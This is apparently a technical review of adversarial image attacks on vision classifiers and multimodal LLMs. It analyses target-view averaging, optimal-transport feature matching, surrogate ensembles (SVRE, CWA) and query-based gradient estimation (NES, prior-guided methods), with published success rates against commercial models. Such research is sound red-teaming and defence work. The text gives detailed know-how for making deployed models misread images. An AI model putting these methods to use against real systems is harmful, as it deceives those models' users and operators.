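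Real neighbours may not lie on opposite sides of the target. If they are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the combined vector is (1.21, 0.21), which is 10 degrees off even without noise. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 22 degrees off. This error is a bias relative to the target, and neither more crops nor more steps can remove it because the auxiliary images stay the same throughout the attack.

The example also indicates how much noise the neighbours can remove. Suppose the transformations add independent noise of equal variance to every embedding, and the neighbours point in almost the same direction as the target. Compared with using the target alone, the variance relative to the squared length of $c$ changes by a factor of

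$$\frac{1+\lambda^2/P}{(1+\lambda)^2}$$

| Total weight $\lambda$ | One neighbour | Two neighbours | Five neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

At the default settings, the neighbours remove at most about 38% of the target noise, and adding more of them hardly helps. The milder transformations could easily have a larger effect. If they halved the typical size of the noise, they alone would remove 75% of its variance.

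### What Theorem 2 compares

Zhao and colleagues support the method with a theorem about "embedding drift", the average distance between a transformed image's embedding and the embedding of the untransformed target. Theorem 2 rests on three assumptions:

- If two images are a certain distance apart in pixel values, their embeddings are at most $L$ times that distance apart.
- An auxiliary image's embedding is on average at most $d$ away from the target's.
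- M-Attack's transformation changes an image by a distance of at most $a$ on average, and M-Attack-V2's by at most $b$, where $b$ is much smaller than $a$.

The theorem gives one bound for each method:

$$\text{drift of M-Attack's target} \le La, \qquad \text{drift of an auxiliary image} \le Lb + d$$

The left bound follows directly from the assumptions about $L$ and $a$. The right bound adds the distance from the transformed auxiliary image to the original one, which is at most $Lb$ on average, and the distance from the original one to the target, which is at most $d$.

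The proof is correct, but it does not show that the auxiliary images drift less, because it only compares upper bounds. Suppose the bound is $La = 1$ for M-Attack and $Lb + d = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$ for the auxiliary images. M-Attack's actual drift could still be 0.3 while that of the auxiliary images is 0.6. Even the bound is smaller for the auxiliary images only if $d$ is less than $L(a-b)$.

The limits are also likely to be too high to be informative, because two embeddings of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. In a 224 by 224 colour picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16/255 has a length of about 24. If such a perturbation can move an embedding by a distance of 1, then $L$ is at least 0.04. A transformation that typically changes each value by 0.2 has a length of about 78, so $La$ is then above 3, more than the maximum distance of 2.

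Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how mild a transformation is. A horizontal flip leaves the content of a photograph intact but can change almost every pixel value. M-Attack-V2 flips its target images half the time, so $b$ may not be much smaller than $a$ even if the embeddings barely change.

The theorem also does not explain why the auxiliary images are useful. With mild transformations and no auxiliary images, the drift limit would be $Lb$, lower than $Lb + d$. The better argument for auxiliary images is the variety they add. A perturbation that matches several related pictures may depend less on how one surrogate represents one picture, which could bring it closer to what the victim recognizes. In that case, moving away from the surrogate's embedding of the target would reduce the bias that matters to the attacker. The theorem cannot show whether this happens because it does not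 involve the victim.

The paper's estimate of $d$ also needs correcting. Zhao and colleagues propose $2(1-s)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the target and the auxiliary image, but for unit vectors this is the squared distance. At a similarity of 0.8 it gives 0.4, but the actual distance is 0.63. The search for neighbours also uses only one encoder, and images that this encoder places close together may be further apart for the other surrogates.

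### How much the neighbours matter in practice

Zhao and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ and the number of neighbours, keeping the rest of M-Attack-V2 fixed. On GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, varying $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 1.0 changed the success rate by at most ten percentage points. With one to five neighbours, the success rate on these two models stayed between 58% and 71%. Repeated runs with identical settings differed by almost as much, so neither test identifies a best value. Results on GPT-6 Luna varied more but showed no consistent trend, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were too easy to mislead for the settings to matter much.

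The weak effect of the number of neighbours agrees with the variance formula, which predicts almost no difference between one neighbour and five at $\lambda = 0.3$. The effect of $\lambda$ is harder to interpret because a higher weight removes more noise but adds more bias, and the two could roughly cancel. Target noise may also have little influence on success once the transformations are mild. Removing the auxiliary images lowered success by only four or five points on two older victims.

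Zhao and colleagues also looked at individual attacks. The successful ones tended to have neat targets with the subject near the centre. They interpret this as a sign that coherent references give a more stable goal, which is plausible, since most crops of such a picture still contain the subject. However, a picture with one obvious subject is also easier to describe, and so easier for the judge to recognize in the victim's answer.

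### Averaging target views for a universal perturbation

Target noise is a bigger concern when the attacker wants a universal perturbation, a single change that works on any source image. In *Make Anything Match Your Target*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) study universal perturbations that make a victim model describe a chosen target. Attacks designed for one image at a time, such as M-Attack, do not produce them. In the paper's tests on GPT-4o, M-Attack's perturbations succeeded on 91.2% of the images they were optimized for, but only 3.4% of the time when added to new images.

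The attacker optimizes a universal perturbation over a small set of source images, here 20. At each step, a direct extension of earlier attacks randomly picks a source image, a crop of it and a crop of the target. Lu and colleagues reduce the noise from the target crop by using $m$ views of the target. If the views are independent, averaging their gradients gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $J$, the loss averaged over all possible views, and divides the variance due to the target view by $m$. The noise from the source choices remains. For example, if the source choices contribute 0.8 to the variance and the target view contributes 0.2, using four target views reduces the target's contribution to 0.05 but the total only from 1 to 0.85.

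The actual attack departs from this calculation by adding a fifth view, centred on the part of the target where the encoder's attention is strongest. This view is not random, so it adds no noise, but it shifts the average towards that region. The shift is a bias relative to $J$, though it may help if the region contains the main subject.

The published pseudocode also takes a separate sign step for each combination of source image and target view, instead of averaging the gradients of different views. These separate steps can lead in a different direction from one step along the average. The pseudocode draws the random views only once, before the first step, so later steps could not correct for an unrepresentative set.

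The ablation comes closest to isolating the effect of the target side, because it treats the source images and their crops the same way throughout. The table gives success rates on new images and, in brackets, on the images used for optimization.

| Target views | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random view | 38.0% (66.7%) | 36.8% (61.3%) | 8.7% (13.8%) |
| Several random views | 46.7% (68.5%) | 44.7% (61.0%) | 11.3% (19.5%) |
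| Several random views and the attention view | 51.0% (78.0%) | 48.0% (68.5%) | 11.7% (25.0%) |

Against GPT-4o and Gemini, using several random views of the target raised success on new images by about eight points but made little difference on the images used for optimization. Less noise should have helped on both. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of views, which keeps the perturbation from relying on details of a single one. Extra updates may also contribute, since the pseudocode takes more steps when there are more views.

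Lu and colleagues also varied the number of random views in their full attack, which gives more weight to source tokens that resemble the target and starts from a perturbation learned on other targets.

| Random target views | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 39.3% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |
| 8 | 64.7% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 61.7% | 60.7% | 17.3% |

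The levelling off after four views is consistent with noise from the target having become small compared with other errors. The jump between two and four views is more surprising. A second view removes half of the target variance, and going from two to four removes only another quarter. Yet the full attack with two views did barely better than the basic attack with one, despite its other improvements. Success need not rise in proportion to the fall in variance, but the $1/m$ rule does not predict this pattern.

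Variety among the source images mattered even more. With four random target views, increasing the number of source images from 2 to 20 raised the success rate against GPT-4o on new images from 9.0% to 61.7%.

### Richer target features

An attacker can also extract more information from each view of the target. FOA-Attack (2025) does this, and Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend it in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their October 2026 version is called IAU-FOA.

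A vision transformer produces one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. FOA-Attack matches the whole-image vectors, as M-Attack does, but it also groups each image's patch vectors into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. It then pairs the clusters of the altered image with those of the target using optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one set of locations to another with the smallest total distance.

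With $n$ clusters per image, each cluster starts with a share of $1/n$. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between cluster $i$ of the altered image and cluster $j$ of the target, and $Q_{ij}$ the share that moves between them. The method chooses $Q$ to minimize

$$\sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,(1-S_{ij})$$

while every cluster sends or receives exactly $1/n$. In practice, it also adds a term that spreads the shares more evenly. It then holds the shares fixed and follows the gradient of $\sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}S_{ij}$, so each share determines how strongly the attack tries to improve that match.

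The requirement to use every cluster equally can force poor matches. Suppose the altered image has one cluster for a person and one for a wall, and the target has one for a dog and one for sand:

| Match | Similarity | Share, fixed totals | Share, IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to dog | 0.8 | 37% | 73% |
| Person to sand | 0.3 | 13% | 10% |
| Wall to dog | 0.4 | 13% | 9% |
| Wall to sand | 0.1 | 37% | 8% |

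With fixed totals, matching the wall to the sand gets as much weight as matching the person to the dog, although the wall and sand have little in common. Jia and colleagues argue that such forced matches favor changes that exploit accidental similarities in one surrogate. IAU-FOA allows clusters to send less than their full share, and relaxes this requirement most for clusters whose best match is poor. The last column applies this rule with the paper's default settings.

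This changes the mean gradient, so it is mainly an attempt to reduce bias. The target still changes, because the attack computes cluster features from one target view at a time and different views give different clusters.

Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a step based on optimal transport helps more on the victim than one that matches every cluster equally to every other. The result covers transport with fixed totals, not the adaptive version. It assumes that improving a correct match on the surrogate helps on the victim and that improving a wrong one is worse, up to some error, which is much of what a theory of transfer would need to explain. The proof also requires correct matches to have clearly higher similarity than wrong ones, by more than about 0.26 with ten clusters and the default settings.

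The experiments give better support. The table shows average success rates over six commercial models, with 100 image pairs for each.

| Version of IAU-FOA | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 85.5% |
| Fixed totals in the transport step | 81.2% |
| No cluster matching | 69.2% |
| No brightness and colour changes | 67.5% |

Cluster matching with fixed totals added 12 points, and the adaptive rule added another four. In a separate comparison on three of the models, relaxing the totals equally for all clusters gave 82.0% and fixed totals gave 82.3%, so any gain comes from adapting to the quality of each match. These tests do not isolate the effect of changing the target, because cluster matching changes the features used for both images.

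Jia and colleagues also compared complete attacks using the same surrogates, budget and number of steps, with 1,000 image pairs for each of the six models. M-Attack succeeded 34.8% of the time, FOA-Attack 39.7%, M-Attack-V2 53.7% and IAU-FOA 75.0%. Jia and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.5 for success, while Zhao and colleagues required only 0.3 in the M-Attack-V2 paper, so the two papers' success rates aren't directly comparable.

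Most of IAU-FOA's lead over M-Attack-V2 depends on averaging gradients over five copies of the source image with different brightness and colours. Without these copies, IAU-FOA succeeded on 67.5% of the 100 image pairs per model, compared with 63.8% for M-Attack-V2. The lead therefore does not show that richer features work better than extra target images.

Richer features and extra target views can also work together. Lu and colleagues apply FOA-Attack's cluster matching to each target view. Their basic attack already adapts FOA-Attack to universal perturbations, but using several random views instead of one still raised success on new images by 8.7 points on GPT-4o.

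## Averaging over several surrogate models

Averaging over crops, neighbours or target views brings the attacker closer to the surrogate's mean gradient, but that mean may still differ from the direction that would mislead the victim. An attacker can therefore also average over several surrogates. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a ten-step momentum attack computed on a ResNet-50 misled four vision transformers on an average of 22.8% of images. Adding three other convolutional networks as surrogates raised this to 54.4% but required four gradients per step instead of one. The gradient relevance attack, which averages over neighbours, reached 63.0% with the ResNet-50 alone, using 21 gradients per step at its published settings. Extra surrogates are therefore not always the best use of extra computation.

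### The surrogate as a random draw

Suppose the attacker draws each surrogate at random from a large population of models, and the victim comes from the same population. The gradient of surrogate $k$ is then $g_k = \mu + \xi_k$, where $\mu$ is the average gradient over the population and $\xi_k$ is specific to that model. If the draws are independent, averaging the gradients of $K$ surrogates divides the variance by $K$, as averaging over crops does.

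Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, build a theory on this picture. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss at image $x$ over the population, and $L_E(x)$ the average over the surrogates. The attacker finds the image $x$ with the highest $L_E$ within the budget, but the most transferable image is $x^*$, which has the highest $L_P$. The gap between them satisfies

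$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(x) \le 2\max_z |L_P(z) - L_E(z)|$$

This holds because $L_E$ is at least as high at $x$ as at $x^*$, so $L_P$ can be lower at $x$ only if $L_E$ and $L_P$ differ at one or both images. Further bounds in the paper support using more surrogates and do not require the surrogates to be drawn independently.

Yao and colleagues also split the loss into two parts. If a model outputs $f$, with population average $\bar f$, and the correct label $y$ is +1 or −1, the average squared loss is

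$$E[(f-y)^2] = (\bar f - y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

They call the variance "diversity" and conclude that attackers should choose strong, diverse surrogates. The equation doesn't establish this, because its variance is over the whole population, not the attacker's selection. A high variance can also mean that many models still label the image correctly. Suppose the correct label is +1. If every model outputs −1, the attack misleads all of them and the average loss is 4. If half output −3 and half output +1, the average loss is 8, but the attack misleads only half of them.

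A better reason to want diverse surrogates is that real models often share architectures and training data, so their errors are not independent. Zheng and colleagues point out that a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer victim do not come from the same distribution of models, even if both were trained on the same images.

Suppose one model's gradient has a variance of 1, of which 0.6 comes from its family of architectures and 0.4 from the individual model. Averaging four surrogates from one family reduces the variance to 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.625. Averaging four surrogates from four different families reduces it to 0.25. If an attacker always uses the same family, that family's part of the error never changes, so it is a bias.

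### Averaging outputs, losses or gradients

An attacker with several surrogate models can average their class probabilities, their logits, or their losses. Averaging the losses gives the same direction as averaging the gradients, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Averaging the probabilities or logits gives a different direction, because the loss is not a linear function of either.

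For example, suppose two models choose between two labels. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and model B, which the attack already misleads, gives it 0.1. Let each model's score be the logarithm of the odds it gives the correct label. Raising pixel 1 lowers both scores at a rate of 10. Raising pixel 2 lowers A's score at a rate of 10 but raises B's at a rate of 5. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, a model's loss rises $1-p$ times as fast as its score falls, so A's rates are multiplied by 0.1 and B's by 0.9.

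| Gradient | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's loss | +1 | +1 |
| B's loss | +9 | −4.5 |
| Average of the losses | +5 | −1.75 |
| Average of the scores | +5 | +1.25 |
| Average of the probabilities | +1.8 | +0.45 |
| Average of the gradients, each scaled to length 1 | +0.80 | +0.13 |

The models' gradients have the same sign at pixel 1 but partly cancel at pixel 2. Averaging the losses moves pixel 2 down because B has the larger gradient, even though the attack already succeeds against B. The other three averages move pixel 2 up, which helps the attack on A, where it has not yet succeeded.

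In *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) average the surrogate models' scores, which they describe as better than averaging probabilities or losses. Averaging outputs is harder for attacks that match feature vectors, because the entries of one encoder's vector do not correspond to those of another's. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of all its encoders with equal weights.

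### Drawing one model at a time

Xiong and colleagues found that the signs of different models' gradients for the same image had very little in common. They argue that plain averaging ignores this variance and so overfits the group of surrogates. Their stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) adds an inner loop to each step:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole ensemble at the current image $x_t$ and store it as $g^{ens}$.
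2. Make a temporary copy of the image, $\tilde x$.
3. Pick one surrogate $k$ at random and compute its gradient at both $\tilde x$ and $x_t$.
4. Correct the gradient at $\tilde x$ by the difference between this surrogate and the ensemble at $x_t$:

$$\tilde g = \nabla J_k(\tilde x) - \big[\nabla J_k(x_t) - g^{ens}\big]$$

5. Add $\tilde g$ to a running sum and move $\tilde x$ by the sign of that sum. Repeat from step 3, for a total of 16 draws with four surrogates.
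6. Discard $\tilde x$, add the running sum to the attack's main momentum and take one sign step from $x_t$.

Suppose two surrogates have gradients of +4 and −2 at a pixel of $x_t$, so the stored average is +1. At $\tilde x$ their gradients are +5 and −4, which average +0.5. Drawing one surrogate at random gives +5 or −4 without the correction, and 5 − (4 − 1) = +2 or −4 − (−2 − 1) = −1 with it. The average is still +0.5, but the correction reduces the gap between the two possible values from 9 to 3.

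The correction comes from SVRG, the training method that also inspired variance tuning. Computing the gradient over a whole training set is slow, so SVRG does it only occasionally. In between, it draws single examples and corrects each one's gradient by the stored difference. SVRE replaces the training examples with surrogate models.

Plain averaging uses every surrogate at every step, so it has no sampling noise to remove, and the analogy does not explain why SVRE should beat it. SVRE creates this noise by drawing one model at a time, then removes most of it. Unlike plain averaging, it also uses gradients from other points. The copy moves by up to 1.6 per draw, so in 16 draws a pixel can cross the whole budget of 16. The running sum approximates the ensemble's gradient added up along this path, which makes SVRE similar to averaging over distant neighbours. The approximation is looser than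 in SVRG because the experiments average the models' scores, so the stored gradient is not the mean of the individual models' gradients.

The table compares SVRE with plain averaging. Attacks on each of the four ordinary classifiers used the other three as surrogates. Attacks on the three adversarially trained victims used all four ordinary classifiers as surrogates.

| Attack | Ordinary, plain | Ordinary, SVRE | Adversarially trained, plain | Adversarially trained, SVRE |
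|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 62.8% | 79.0% | 22.4% | 34.1% |
| Momentum | 84.1% | 93.6% | 44.0% | 54.2% |
| Momentum with blur | 86.0% | 91.3% | 67.1% | 84.4% |

With four surrogates, SVRE computes 36 gradients per step, compared with four for plain averaging. Xiong and colleagues tested whether the extra gradients explain SVRE's gain by giving plain averaging more steps, but its success rate fell. However, extra steps often hurt transfer, so computing the extra gradients at neighbouring points or on transformed copies of the image would have made a stronger baseline.

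Later comparisons disagree about the size of the gain. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four ResNets as surrogates and tested the attacks on three vision transformers. The average success rate was 66.5% for SVRE and 58.3% for a plain momentum attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the averages on four transformers were 54.2% for SVRE and 54.4% for the momentum attack.

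### Looking for a common weakness

Chen and colleagues argue that reducing the variance between models does not necessarily improve transfer. Their common weakness attack (CWA) looks for an image that is close to a peak of every surrogate's loss, in a region where those losses are flat. If model $i$'s nearest peak is at $p_i$, its loss at $x$ falls short of the peak by about

$$\tfrac12 (x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)$$

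where $H_i$ describes how sharply the loss curves downwards. Take a single pixel and a curvature of 2. If two models' losses peak at changes of +3 and +5, a change of +4 costs each of them 1. If the peaks are at 0 and +8, the same change costs each of them 16.

The attacker does not know where each surrogate's loss peaks, so CWA uses the gradients instead. Where the average loss of two surrogates peaks, their gradients cancel exactly. At one pixel they might be +3 and −3, with a product of −9, or +0.1 and −0.1, with a product of −0.01. Small gradients mean that the image is near each model's own peak, provided the curvature is similar. Raising the dot product of the gradients therefore favours images where they oppose each other less strongly.

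Each step of CWA first moves the image slightly in the direction that weakens the attack, much as reverse adversarial perturbation does, to favour flat regions. It then moves along each surrogate's gradient in turn, and the total movement gives the update. Taking turns matters because model 2's gradient is computed after the move along model 1's. For small steps of size $\beta$, and leaving out the rescaling of each gradient to equal length, this changes model 2's gradient from $g_2$ to about $g_2 + \beta H_2 g_1$, where $H_2$ now stands for the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. Averaged over both orders, the extra movement is

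$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}\big(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2\big) = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

so the image moves towards greater agreement as well as higher loss. The experiments do not satisfy the assumption of small steps. They set $\beta$ to 50, while a perturbation that uses the full budget at every pixel has a length of only about 24.

CWA's results depend strongly on the surrogates. With four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, one of them a transformer, taking turns raised success on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, by nearly 30 points over a momentum attack. Chen and colleagues explain that plain averaging drowns out the one surrogate that resembles the victim. With only the four ResNets, taking turns lowered success on the same victim from 52.9% to 48.8%, and the full CWA lowered it to 46.6%. CWA still raised success on a 16-layer VGG network from 90.8% to 99.4%.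 Agreement among ResNets thus seems to be a good guide to other convolutional networks but a poor one to transformers.

The step towards flat regions was less sensitive to the choice of surrogates. With the four ResNets, this step alone raised the success rate on ViT-B/16 to 61.9%.

### Which models are averaged

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which adjust the weights or regularize the gradients do better than equal-weight averaging, but their own results give little support for this. On the four vision transformers, equal-weight averaging succeeded 54.4% of the time and the four methods they cite between 39.7% and 55.3%, with CWA the lowest. The best attack in this comparison, at 71.0%, instead fine-tunes a surrogate and attacks many versions of it sampled from a probability distribution over its parameters.

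Variants of one surrogate do not always help. Ghost Networks, an attack that creates variants by randomly disabling parts of a network, did worse than most of the other attacks, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to limited diversity. Different architectures can also be too similar. When Chen and colleagues replaced the four ResNets with three Inception-type networks and one ResNet, the plain momentum attack's average success on three transformers fell from 58.3% to 56.6%. Both sets were entirely convolutional, so the added variety may not have brought the average gradient any closer to a transformer's.

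Zhao and colleagues changed only the surrogates in M-Attack-V2, keeping its crop averaging, auxiliary targets and momentum the same. The original surrogates were all CLIP encoders, which learn to match images with captions. Adding two models of other kinds raised the success rate from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 76% to 83% on GPT-6 Luna. Success with the original surrogates varied between runs, and the gains over the best of those runs are only four to seven points.

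Noise reduction probably explains little of this gain. Going from four models to six reduces the variance by at most a third, the same as going from 10 crops to 15, and even eight times as many crops brought only modest gains. The added models more likely helped by changing the mean gradient.

As an example of how this reduces bias, suppose the victim's gradient is (1, 0, 0), and four similar surrogates all have a mean gradient of (1, 1, 0), where the second entry is an error they share. The cosine between their average and the victim's gradient is 0.71. Neither more crops nor two more surrogates of the same kind would change it. Two surrogates with a mean gradient of (1, 0, 1) have an error just as large, but in another direction. Adding them changes the average to (1, 0.67, 0.33) and raises the cosine to 0.80. In Zheng and colleagues' bound, this corresponds to a smaller discrepancy term.

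A different surrogate can also increase the bias if it has little in common with the victim, as may have happened with LeNet. The best surrogates also vary by victim. Zhao and colleagues tried four pairs of encoders on older victims. One pair succeeded on 70% of images on Claude 3.7, where the others reached at most 16%, but the same pair did worst on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six larger sets, each combining that pair with two other encoders, succeeded on 59% to 73% of images on Claude 3.7 and on at least 90% on the other two victims. A mixed set therefore did nearly as well on each victim as the best pair for that victim, or better, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know in advance which pair is best.

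The rest of the attack still matters. When Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with the surrogates of a rival method, MPCAttack, it beat that method by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models. The two attacks differ in more than how they combine the surrogates, so this comparison does not show how much that difference contributed.

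## Gradients estimated from queries and defences that add noise

A query attack avoids the bias of using surrogates because it estimates the victim's own gradient. The estimate is very noisy, but the noise is sampling error, so more queries reduce it. Some defences try to prevent this by adding noise to the victim's outputs.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

Suppose the victim returns class probabilities, so the attacker can compute the loss $J$ for any image. Let $g$ be the victim's gradient at the image $x$, and $d$ the number of pixel values. The attacker estimates $g$ as follows:

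1. Draw a random direction $u$, with an independent Gaussian number for each pixel value.
2. Query the victim at $x$ and at the probe $x + wu$, where $w$ is small.
3. Divide the change in the loss by $w$. This gives the rate at which the loss rises along $u$, which is approximately $u\cdot g$.
4. Multiply $u$ by this rate.
5. Repeat for $n$ directions and average the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+wu_i)-J(x)}{w}\,u_i$$

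For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the gradient is (3, 1). Along (1, 1) the loss rises at a rate of 4, which contributes (4, 4). Along (1, −1) it rises at a rate of 2, which contributes (2, −2). The average is (3, 1), the true gradient. Random directions do not average out this exactly, and an attacker can usually query far fewer directions than there are pixel values.

Ilyas and colleagues use a version called natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates the gradient of the loss smoothed over nearby images. This gradient differs from $g$ by a smoothing bias that more queries do not remove. The bias should be small because they set $w$ to about a quarter of one brightness level, compared with the width of 15 that worked well for smoothing a surrogate. A smaller $w$ would reduce the bias further, but rounding and noise in the victim's answers would then distort the tiny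 differences between scores.

### How accurate the estimate is

To find the expected cosine between $\hat g$ and $g$, scale $g$ to length 1 and let $a_i = u_i\cdot g$, which is a standard Gaussian number. The estimate is then the average of the vectors $a_iu_i$. Its dot product with $g$ averages $E[a_i^2] = 1$. Its squared length averages

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_k E[a_ia_k\,u_i\cdot u_k] = \frac{n(d+2)+n(n-1)}{n^2} = \frac{n+d+1}{n}$$

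The $n$ terms with $i = k$ each contribute $d+2$, because $E[a_i^4]$ is 3 and the other $d-1$ components of $u_i$ contribute 1 each. The remaining terms each contribute 1, because $a_iu_i$ equals $g$ on average. Dividing the squared dot product by the squared length gives

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{n}{n+d+1} \approx \frac{n}{n+d}$$

This is the earlier averaging formula with a squared signal-to-noise ratio of $1/(d+1)$ per direction. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so 1,000 directions give a cosine of about 0.08, and 10,000 give 0.25. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that the expected squared cosine is $n/d$ if the directions are exactly perpendicular to one another. The difference matters only when $n$ is large. With as many directions as pixel values, perpendicular directions recover the gradient completely,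 while independent Gaussian ones reach a cosine of 0.71.

At a cosine of 0.08, the sign is correct only about 53% of the time for a pixel value with a typical gradient, but this can still be useful. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested one full-budget sign step in which a randomly chosen 20% of the signs were correct and the rest were set at random, so about 60% were correct. This step misled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

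Taking many steps also helps, because the errors in different steps are independent. In targeted attacks on an Inception-v3 classifier, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step, in 25 pairs. By the formula, each step's estimate has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. But the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps. If the gradient stayed constant, the average over those steps would have a cosine of about 0.15. Measuring one gradient pixel by pixel would take 536,406 queries. By contrast, in tests by Liu and colleagues, targeted attacks from a single surrogate almost never transferred, even though the surrogate's gradients had no sampling error.

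### Paired probes

NES queries the victim at both $x + wu$ and $x - wu$ and uses

$$\frac{J(x+wu)-J(x-wu)}{2w}\,u$$

Pairing a forward probe with a backward one cancels the effect of curvature. Suppose the loss at distance $s$ along $u$ is $2s + 30s^2$ above its starting value, so the true slope at the start is 2. With a probe distance of $w = 0.1$, the forward probe raises the loss by 0.5 and the backward probe raises it by 0.1. The one-sided estimate is 0.5/0.1 = 5, while the paired estimate is (0.5 − 0.1)/0.2 = 2.

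Pairing uses two queries per direction, while one-sided probes can all share a single query at $x$. With 1,000 queries, the attacker can test 500 paired directions or 999 one-sided ones, and the expected cosines are 0.06 and 0.08 respectively. One-sided probes should be more efficient when probes are very short, because curvature then matters little. Consistent with this, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* that a one-sided method needed an average of 1,309 queries per successful attack on Inception-v3, while NES needed 1,718.

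### Reusing estimates and sharing values between pixels

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proved that NES is close to least squares, which is the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Reducing the number of queries further therefore requires prior knowledge about the gradient, and they identified two kinds.

The gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack, successive true gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Another attack therefore keeps its gradient estimate from one step to the next and uses two queries per step to correct it.

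Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per tile and colour. With 4 by 4 tiles, the 150,528 unknown values become 9,408. If the cosine between the tiled gradient and the full one is 0.6, then 1,000 directions give a cosine of 0.6 × 0.31 = 0.19, compared with 0.08 without tiles. Tiling also biases the estimate, so the cosine can never exceed 0.6. In this example, estimating every value separately gives a higher cosine only above about 70,000 directions.

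The table shows their results for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Reusing estimates | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Reusing estimates, with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

On the images where NES succeeded, reusing estimates saved 30% of queries, and adding tiles raised the saving to 59%. Reusing estimates appears to save nothing in the middle column because that average includes harder images on which NES failed.

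Old gradient estimates become less useful when the attack takes longer steps. Cheng, Wu and Zhu proved a lower bound on how well the previous estimate matches the new gradient, and this bound falls to zero at the step size that would be best for an ordinary gradient method. In their targeted attacks on handwritten digits, reusing the last estimate still reduced the median number of queries from 777 to 484.

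### A surrogate's gradient as a guide

A surrogate's gradient can also guide the queries. Suppose the attacker measures the victim's slope along the surrogate's gradient and along $q$ random directions, all perpendicular to one another. If $D$ is the squared cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's, the expected squared cosine of the combined estimate is

$$D + \frac{q}{d-1}(1-D)$$

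according to Cheng, Wu and Zhu. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 has $D = 0.01$. For a 224 by 224 image, this is worth about 1,500 random directions, yet measuring the slope along it takes one query. Nearly perpendicular gradients can therefore still be very useful. The attacker also does not inherit the surrogate's bias, because the victim's answers determine how much weight the surrogate's direction gets. A useless surrogate wastes one query per step.

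The earlier method by Cheng, Dong and colleagues, prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF), instead tilts the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient. It estimates the cosine between the two models' gradients and uses this to calculate the best amount of tilt. With 50 directions per step and 268,203 pixel values, it uses the surrogate's gradient alone whenever the cosine exceeds about 0.02. In practice, the surrogate was most useful early in the attack.

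The table gives the mean number of queries per successful attack, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. All success rates were above 97%.

| Prior knowledge | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Tiles | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Surrogate | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| Both | 649 | 250 | 232 |

The surrogate saved 61% of queries on the ResNet-50, which has a similar architecture, and 43% on Inception-v3.

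Later work improved the surrogate's gradient itself. A loss gradient is a weighted sum of the class scores' gradients, and the weights depend on the model's predicted probabilities. *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the surrogate's loss the same weights as the victim's. This cut the average number of queries in existing surrogate-guided attacks by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9.

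### When the victim returns only a label

Estimating a gradient is much harder without scores. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the missing score with a measure of how highly the target label ranks, on average, when they add random noise to the image. Their label-only attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries.

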